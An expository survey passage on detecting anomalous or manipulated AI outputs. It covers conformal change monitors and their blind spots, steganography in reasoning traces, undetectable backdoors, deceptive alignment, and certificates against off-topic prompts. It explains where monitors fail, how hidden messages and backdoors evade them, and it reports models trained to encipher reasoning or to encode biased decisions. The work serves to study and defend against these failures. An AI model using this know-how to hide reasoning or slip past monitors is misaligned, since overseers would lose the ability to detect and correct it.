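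The bets are only approximately fair, because the calibration average differs from the true one. Zhou and colleagues prove that the average run length reaches its target as the calibration set grows, and in nearly all their simulations 30 calibration outputs were enough. But that average is again taken over many possible calibration sets. Suppose half of all normal outputs have some feature, but only 12 of the 30 calibration outputs do. A shortfall at least this large occurs about 18% of the time. With λ = 0.5, a bettor who keeps betting that the feature has become more common multiplies their money by 1.3 when it is present and by 0.8 when it is absent. The money grows by about 2% per normal output, so a detector with a threshold of 1,000 will typically raise a false alarm within a few hundred outputs. The average run length over all calibration sets can still exceed 1,000, because with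 luckier sets the detector almost never raises a false alarm.

Zhou and colleagues compared detection delays on three kinds of data:

- In restaurant reviews, the share that mentioned the atmosphere rose from 52% to 88%. The monitor that asked questions was the fastest. It was only slightly slower than a benchmark that knew the true change in the embeddings.
- In bird photographs, the share of birds with yellow bills or white crowns rose sharply. An ensemble that averaged the embedding and question monitors was the fastest, followed by the question monitor alone.
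- In a hospital's rheumatology department, an AI system that drafts clinical notes received an update. The embedding monitor and the ensemble were the fastest. The questions were more useful for explaining the change, because they showed that doctors now removed unnecessary content less often.

A fixed monitor set to detect reviews about atmosphere was surprisingly slow, perhaps because the embedding of the text describing the change didn't closely match the change itself. All the changes came after only 50 or 100 outputs, so the results don't show how the learned monitors handle a change after months of normal traffic.

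### Conformal blindness

Betting on p-values cannot detect a change that leaves the distribution of the scores the same. *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) shows that such a change can be very large, even when the score is ideal for prediction.

In his example, each observation is a pair of numbers, x and y. They could be the lengths of a prompt and its answer, each measured relative to its usual value. Both follow bell curves with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 1/2. The task is to predict y from x, and the score is the true probability density of y given x.

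For a given x, y follows a bell curve with mean x/2 and variance 3/4, so the score depends only on the size of the prediction error, y − x/2. Before the change, this error has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 + 1/4 − 1/2 = 3/4. If the means of x and y move to a and b while the variances and correlation stay the same, the error keeps its variance and its mean becomes

b − a/2.

A move to (2, 2) gives a mean error of 2 − 1 = 1, so the scores change. But a move to (20, 10) gives a mean error of 10 − 10 = 0, as does a move to any other point on the line b = a/2. The errors then have exactly the same distribution as before, and the p-values remain independent and uniform.

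Hallberg Szabadváry simulated 10,000 observations before each change and 10,000 after it. With the move to (2, 2), the money rose sharply right after the change and ended above 10²⁵⁵ dollars. With the move to (20, 10), the money kept falling, even though the old and new observations formed two completely separate clusters.

The missed shift doesn't harm the predictions. Intervals for y based on x still contain the true value as often as they should, and they are no wider than before. In the prompt example, users have started writing much longer prompts and the answers have lengthened in proportion, so the model is responding as it always did. An operator who cares only about prediction quality doesn't need an alarm.

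An operator who wants to know about the new traffic can add a second score, the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an observation is from the old centre, taking the correlation into account. About 99% of the old observations lie within 3 units of that centre, while the new centre is 20 units away. The operator can combine the two scores into a weighted average, which detects this shift but may miss others, or run a separate monitor for each score at half the α, which raises each monitor's alarm threshold from 100 dollars to 200. Hallberg Szabadváry warns that stricter thresholds can make subtle changes harder to detect, but when the money grows as fast as in the running example, doubling the threshold delays the alarm by only one or two outputs.

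The choice of score determines which changes a monitor can detect. A monitor that scores answers only by length and token entropy will miss a fault that inserts wrong dates without changing either, no matter how long the monitor runs.

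## Manipulated outputs designed to look normal

A fault escapes detection only by chance, but an adversary who knows the detector can choose outputs that it accepts. In the earlier example with two bell curves, a threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate catches about 75% of anomalies, but only if their scores follow the second curve. If adversaries can achieve their goal with outputs that score below the threshold, the detector may catch none of them.

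The false-alarm rate stays at 1% because it depends only on normal outputs. It changes only if the adversary can tamper with the description of normal behaviour, for example by getting bad outputs into the calibration set.

To guarantee power against an adversary, the operator has to find the output the detector is least likely to flag among all those that would serve the adversary's purpose. Any useful guarantee therefore needs a limit on what the adversary controls or on which outputs would serve its purpose.

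### When manipulated outputs have the normal distribution

Steganography means hiding a message in something that looks ordinary, such as a text. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) restates Cachin's information-theoretic account of it from 2004. Let P₀ be the distribution of innocent texts and P₁ the distribution of texts with a hidden message. A scheme is ε-secure if the Kullback–Leibler divergence of P₁ from P₀ is at most ε.

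Pinsker's inequality then limits the total variation distance to √(ε/2), and no detector's power can exceed its false-alarm rate by more than that distance. If ε = 0.02, the difference is at most 0.1, or ten percentage points. More texts help the detector, because divergences add up over independent texts. With 25 texts the divergence can reach 0.5, which limits the distance to at most 0.5. From 100 texts onwards, the inequality no longer limits the detector's power.

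If ε is zero, the two distributions are identical and the scheme is perfectly secure. No test on the outputs can then have more power than its false-alarm rate, however many texts it examines. Replay can still limit how much information gets through, because the verifier has the recorded seed as well as the outputs.

### Why no detector works against every anomaly

Manipulated outputs rarely match normal ones perfectly, but a detector that must handle every possible anomaly has a similar problem. Suppose there are 1,000 possible outputs, all equally likely under the normal distribution, and a detector flags ten of them, giving a false-alarm rate of 1%. Now consider 1,000 anomalous sources, each of which always produces a different one of these outputs. Whichever ten outputs the detector flags, it catches only ten of the sources, so its average power is 1%, the same as if it had flagged 1%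 of outputs at random.

If some normal outputs are rarer than others, the detector can flag many rare ones without exceeding 1%, and it will catch more of the 1,000 sources. But this works only if the anomalies consist of rare outputs, which is an assumption. *Understanding failures in out-of-distribution detection with deep generative models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) makes the general point that no method can guarantee better than chance performance without an assumption about which anomalies matter.

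Fang and Li (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, treat out-of-distribution detection as a learning problem in which the training data contain no anomalies. They find a necessary condition for learnability and use it to prove several impossibility theorems.

Learning can fail when the only training data are normal outputs. Suppose 10% of normal outputs have some feature, and half of the outputs in deployment are anomalous. If every anomaly has the feature, the best rule flags outputs with the feature and is wrong 5% of the time. If no anomaly has it, the best rule flags outputs without the feature and is wrong 45% of the time. Normal outputs look the same in both cases, so the learner has to return the same rule in both, however many normal outputs it is given. Flagging outputs with the feature is wrong 55% of the time in the second case, and flagging outputs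 without it is wrong 95% of the time in the first.

The problem disappears if the operator knows that anomalies always have the feature more often than normal outputs do. Flagging outputs with the feature is then the best rule against every permitted anomaly. Fang and Li similarly find that the conditions of some of their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice, and give necessary and sufficient conditions for learnability in several practical scenarios.

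*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) turns several negative results into positive ones by replacing uniform learnability with a weaker requirement, non-uniform learnability. Uniform learnability requires one sample size that is large enough for every permitted anomaly, while non-uniform learnability lets the sample size depend on the anomaly. Suppose outputs are points on a line, normal outputs fill an unknown interval, and the detector flags any output further than r from all the normal examples it has seen. The operator reduces r slowly as the sample grows. Any anomaly at a fixed distance from the interval will eventually be flagged, but the closer it is, the larger the sample has to be.

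The weaker guarantee is useful against a bug, which stays the same while the operator collects more data, but less useful against an adversary who can choose the anomaly after learning the sample size.

### The backdoor detection game

A backdoor is a modification that makes a model behave differently on inputs that contain a secret trigger. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies when a defender can recognize the trigger at the moment someone uses it. The paper focuses on this version of the problem because earlier work had shown that some backdoors are undetectable if the defender has the model but no suspicious input.

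The game uses functions that answer yes or no, and it has four steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some class.
2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
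4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f with a fresh random input or f\* with the trigger, and has to decide which. The defender sees a complete description of the function and can collect random examples of its behaviour.

Unlike most of the tests so far, this one requires access to the model itself. The defender doesn't have the original function for comparison.

The order of the first two steps is essential. Take the class of functions that output yes on exactly one input. If the attacker chooses f first, f will almost always output no on a random trigger, so the attacker can change that output only by making the trigger the one input with a yes. The defender can then reject whenever the output is yes and will almost never be wrong. But if the attacker knows the trigger before choosing f, it can choose an f that outputs yes on the trigger and an f\* that outputs yes on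 some other random input. Whether given f or f\*, the defender then sees a function with a yes at a random place and an unrelated input, so it can only guess which one it has.

### What an unlimited defender can do

With unlimited computing time, the defender's success depends almost entirely on ε and on the VC dimension d of the class. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable probability of winning is

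max(1/2, 1 − constant × dε),

where the constant lies between fixed limits when d is large.

Their defender collects about 1/(5ε) examples of the function's behaviour, uses them to predict what the function should output on the given input, and repeats this many times with new examples. If most predictions disagree with the actual output, the defender rejects the input.

The method works because a backdoor that affects few inputs rarely shows up in the examples. Each set of examples has at most a 20% chance of including an input on which f and f\* differ. The other sets match the original function, and a learning method from 1994 uses them to predict that function's output on a random input, with an error rate of at most d divided by roughly the number of examples. The majority vote removes most of the remaining errors. The defender loses at most about 15dε of the time, which is 0.15% when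 d = 10 and ε = 0.001%.

The defence fails when ε is as large as 1/d. The attacker can then pick d inputs that the class can label in every possible way, make them equally likely, and start from a random labelling. Changing the answer on one input produces another random labelling, which looks no different from the first.

These bounds are weak for a large neural network. If d is a billion, the bound of 15dε guarantees a loss rate below 1% only when the backdoor affects fewer than about one input in 1.5 trillion.

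### What an efficient defender can do

The learning method in that proof takes exponential time. The defender can instead use an efficient learning algorithm if the class has one, so every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable. Some classes are efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable, at least in a theoretical model where programs can consult a shared random function.

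Decision trees show how a defence can be faster than learning. A decision tree checks one yes-or-no variable at a time until it reaches a leaf that holds the answer. Suppose the tree has at most 1,000 leaves and all inputs are equally likely. A leaf more than 20 checks deep receives fewer than one input in a million, so fewer than 0.1% of random inputs reach any leaf that deep, and rejecting them all gives a false-alarm rate below 0.1%.

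The rule also detects narrow backdoors. If the trigger reaches a leaf at depth a in the original tree and depth b in the backdoored one, the two trees give different outputs on every input that matches the trigger on the a + b checks along those paths. These inputs make up at least 1/2^(a + b) of all inputs. If the backdoor affects fewer than one input in 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion), a + b must exceed 40. A random trigger almost always has a ≤ 20, so b exceeds 20 and the rule rejects the trigger. The defender needs no examples and only has to evaluate the tree once.

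Christiano and colleagues show that no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which includes any computation of moderate size, if two standard cryptographic assumptions hold. The first is that some functions, called one-way functions, are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The second is that an efficient program can rewrite any circuit so that its inner workings don't reveal which of several equivalent circuits it came from. Under these assumptions, an attacker can change the answer on a single input, and no defender with realistic computing time can detect the change noticeably better than by guessing. A defender with unlimited time would nearly always succeed.

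The result depends on the defender not having the attacker's secret key, which would make the trigger easy to recognize in the same construction. Records of how a model was built or trained may therefore make detection possible where inspecting the finished model isn't enough.

The main open question is whether any natural class is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. Christiano and colleagues suggest circuits of logarithmic depth as a candidate, because these are known to be hard to learn under a cryptographic assumption. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Information Theory and Cryptography* also lists finding such a class as an open problem.

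The researchers are concerned about deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves cooperatively when it sees signs of training and uncooperatively otherwise. They acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect, because the attacker's method in the game has to work for a random trigger, while a deceptive model need not respond to random cues. A defence based on learning might exploit this difference, but it would also rely on the kind of process that produced the deception. They are more hopeful about defences that examine how the model computes its answer, as the one for decision trees does.

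### Comparing how useful a text is to different readers

Cachin's definition compares suspicious texts with a known distribution of innocent ones. Anwar and colleagues argue that no such distribution is available for reasoning traces, the texts in which a language model works through a problem before it answers. Collecting innocent traces would require already knowing which traces hide something. Hidden content can also look ordinary, and training can produce strange but harmless text, so odd wording isn't a reliable sign of hidden content.

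They propose to measure what readers can do with a text. The Receiver is a reader who may know the code, and the Sentinel is a trusted reader of similar ability who doesn't. An auditor gives both the same task, with and without the text, and scores their answers. The usable information for each reader is

best average score with the text − best average score without it,

and the steganographic gap is the Receiver's usable information minus the Sentinel's. Dividing the gap by the Receiver's usable information gives a normalized gap, which is 0 if the text helps both readers equally and 1 if it helps only the Receiver. In one experiment the text raised the Receiver's accuracy by 52 percentage points and the Sentinel's by 37. The gap was 15 points, or 0.29 after normalization.

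The classical limit is a special case. Suppose half of the texts contain a hidden message, the task is to say whether a given text does, and the Receiver can always tell from the text. Without the text, both readers are right half the time. With it, the best possible Sentinel is right with probability (1 + TV)/2. The usable information is 1/2 for the Receiver and TV/2 for the Sentinel, so the normalized gap is 1 − TV. For other tasks, the gap can be positive even when the hidden message doesn't change the distribution of texts, because the Receiver's better performance reveals the message.

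### Experiments with the gap

Current models have only limited steganographic abilities, so Anwar and colleagues created the hidden content artificially. They first enciphered a growing share of the words in reasoning traces for mathematics and other problems before showing the traces to the Sentinel. When the Sentinel was the same model as the Receiver, the normalized gap rose smoothly from 0 when no words were enciphered to 1 when all were.

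In a second experiment, they trained models to keep track of coin flips using code words. A model with four code words had a gap of 0.92 relative to a Sentinel that knew none of them, and one with two code words had a gap of 0.70. The gap was about zero when the Receiver and the Sentinel were the same model. In a third experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 to write enciphered reasoning about programs with a secret backdoor. More training widened the gap in recovering the secret. Sentinels based on GPT-4.1 had smaller gaps than those based on the newer GPT-5, possibly because they had more in common with the Receiver.

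The size of the gap can depend on the task. A cipher that changed words but not numbers left the gap near zero when readers solved mathematical problems, but the same traces produced a large gap when readers looked for remarks showing that the model had detected it was being evaluated.

The measure counts a signal as hidden only if the Sentinel can't use it. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarize loan applications and then decide on them, on data where the outcome depended on nationality. The model learned to write negative summaries for one nationality and positive ones for the other without naming either. Both readers could predict the decision from the summary with 88% accuracy, so there was no positive gap, even though a person checking for discrimination would want to know about those summaries.

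### What the gap assumes

The auditor must be able to intercept the text and show it to both readers, test their responses without real-world harm, and see the hidden content's effect during the test. Reasoning traces usually meet the first two conditions. The third fails if the hidden content becomes useful only after the test.

The two readers must also be equally good at using the open content of the text. If the Receiver is better at it, the gap between them can cause a false alarm. Anwar and colleagues give an example in which the text is just a noisy measurement with no hidden message. A capable Receiver uses it to raise its accuracy from 50% to 69%, while a Sentinel that can't interpret it stays at 50%, which leaves a gap of 19 points. Conversely, a Receiver that is weaker than the Sentinel, or that doesn't do its best on the task, can hide a real gap.

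Anwar and colleagues prove that no finite list of tasks can detect every hidden message. For any such list, some hidden message produces a zero gap on every task in it and a positive gap on another task. A message can also be useless during the audit but useful in deployment, where the Receiver has additional information. Adding tasks never makes evasion easier, but an auditor needs some idea of what the hidden information would be used for.

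The gap also comes without a false-alarm rate. An auditor estimates the gap from four accuracies. If each accuracy is near 50% and comes from 400 independent answers, its standard error is 2.5 points. If the four errors are also independent, the gap has a standard error of 5 points, so a test at α = 1% requires a gap of about 12 points. This threshold accounts only for sampling error, not for differences in the readers' abilities.

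### From a weak signal to strong evidence

A related open question from AISI is how an auditor can turn a weak signal of steganography into stronger evidence. In the agenda's example, an auditor can sometimes get a model to translate its hidden reasoning into plain language, but the model often claims to have bad intentions when it doesn't.

If the error rates were known, we could use betting to test for hidden reasoning. Suppose the signal appears in 30% of honest cases and 45% of cases with hidden reasoning. If hidden reasoning is present, likelihood-ratio bets typically turn $1 into $100 after about 90 cases.

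The difficulty is justifying the 30%. Measuring it requires cases known to be honest, which is the same circular problem that rules out a reference distribution. If the true rate is 35%, the bets are no longer fair. Ninety confessions from one model are also not 90 independent pieces of evidence, because a model that tends to invent confessions will do so repeatedly.

### Bounding forbidden outputs for every prompt

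Some operators care less about hidden content than about a model leaving its assigned subject, as when a user tricks a health-advice chatbot into helping with tax fraud. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, give a guarantee that holds for every prompt, including prompts that an attacker designs with full knowledge of the model. Their method, VALID, adds a small guide model G, trained only on texts from the permitted domain, to the main model L:

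1. L writes an answer y to the prompt x.
2. VALID compares the probability that L gave to the answer with the probability that G gives to it. G doesn't see the prompt.
3. If log₂(L(y | x)/G(y)) is at most kN, where N is the number of tokens in the answer and k is a chosen threshold, the user receives the answer.
4. Otherwise L tries again, up to T times in total, after which the system declines to answer.

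The bound takes two lines to derive. On any one attempt, the system can return y only if y passes the test, which means that L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y). The probability of writing and returning y on that attempt is therefore at most 2^(kN) × G(y). There are at most T attempts, so

probability of returning y ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(y).

The prompt doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so no prompt can raise the bound.

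Suppose T = 1, k = 5 and a forbidden answer has 20 tokens. If G gives each token a probability of about one in 1,000, or 2⁻¹⁰, the bound is 2¹⁰⁰ × 2⁻²⁰⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. If G gives each token a probability of one in 16, the bound is 2²⁰, which is above 1 and so rules out nothing. A good guide therefore has to assign very low probability to forbidden texts and reasonably high probability to permitted ones.

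This is a guarantee against misses, which is rare when an adversary is involved. VALID can offer it without recognizing every attack because it lets through only answers that are plausible under a model of the permitted domain, and an attacker has no influence on that model's training.

### The limits and cost of the certificate

The bound applies to one text at a time. Emde and colleagues consider a service that answers ten requests a second and is allowed one forbidden response a year, and suggest certifying each forbidden text at about 10⁻⁹. With 315 million requests a year, that keeps any single text within the limit. But if 10,000 forbidden texts each have a probability of 10⁻⁹, the certificate allows about 3,000 forbidden responses a year.

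Adding up the bound over all forbidden texts of N tokens gives T × 2^(kN) times the total probability that G assigns to them. In the example the multiplier is 2¹⁰⁰, and no feasible number of samples from G could show that this probability is small enough to offset it. Emde and colleagues call the sum intractable and instead report the worst bound over a finite set of out-of-domain test texts, which provides little information about forbidden texts unlike those in the set.

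Tests of the method covered Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. With k set to refuse 10% of legitimate texts, 95% of the out-of-domain texts in every test had a bound below 10⁻¹⁰. The medical system used Llama 3 8B and a guide with 184 million parameters. With one attempt per question, it had to refuse 15% of legitimate answers to get the bound below 10⁻⁵ for every out-of-domain test text.

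Refusals also make the system less useful. Without restrictions, the medical model scored 73.4% on PubMedQA, a benchmark of questions about biomedical research. With a certificate, a question counted as correct only if VALID would also have let the correct full answer through. The score fell to 66.7% with a certificate of 10⁻⁵ and to 47.7% with one of 10⁻¹⁰. Allowing more attempts reduces refusals considerably, and the bound grows only in proportion to the number of attempts, T.

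Because the guide isn't given the prompt, it can accept an answer that fits the domain but doesn't answer the question. In an example from the paper, "Once a year" is a good answer to how often a tax report is due but a terrible answer to how often to shower. The guide also represents meaning poorly and often can't distinguish a correct statement from its opposite. VALID therefore offers little protection against an attacker who stays on the subject and changes a dose or a diagnosis.

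### A pretrained guide model

The guide in VALID is trained from scratch using only texts in the permitted domain, which may be scarce. *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) presents PRISM, which starts from a pretrained model, Llama 3.2 1B. Such a model assigns high probability to text on many subjects, so it needs further training to become a useful guide. For this training, PRISM uses 20,000 medical answers and 20,000 texts on other subjects, including real conversations with ChatGPT.

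PRISM-GA and PRISM-BC performed best of PRISM's four versions. PRISM-GA trains the guide to give medical answers a high probability and the other texts a low one. PRISM-BC turns the guide into a classifier that gives each answer a single score for whether it belongs to the domain. Zhang and colleagues report that, across eight combinations of data and perturbations, both versions reject out-of-domain answers better than VALID and give tighter bounds.

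The classifier's bound supports a weaker guarantee. The derivation doesn't require G's probabilities to add up to 1, so the bound for a single text also holds with any positive score that doesn't depend on the prompt. But the scores of all forbidden texts can add up to any amount, so they can't limit the total probability of a forbidden answer, even in principle. Both versions also learn from examples of what to reject, so their bounds may be much looser for an off-topic text that resembles neither those examples nor the test data.
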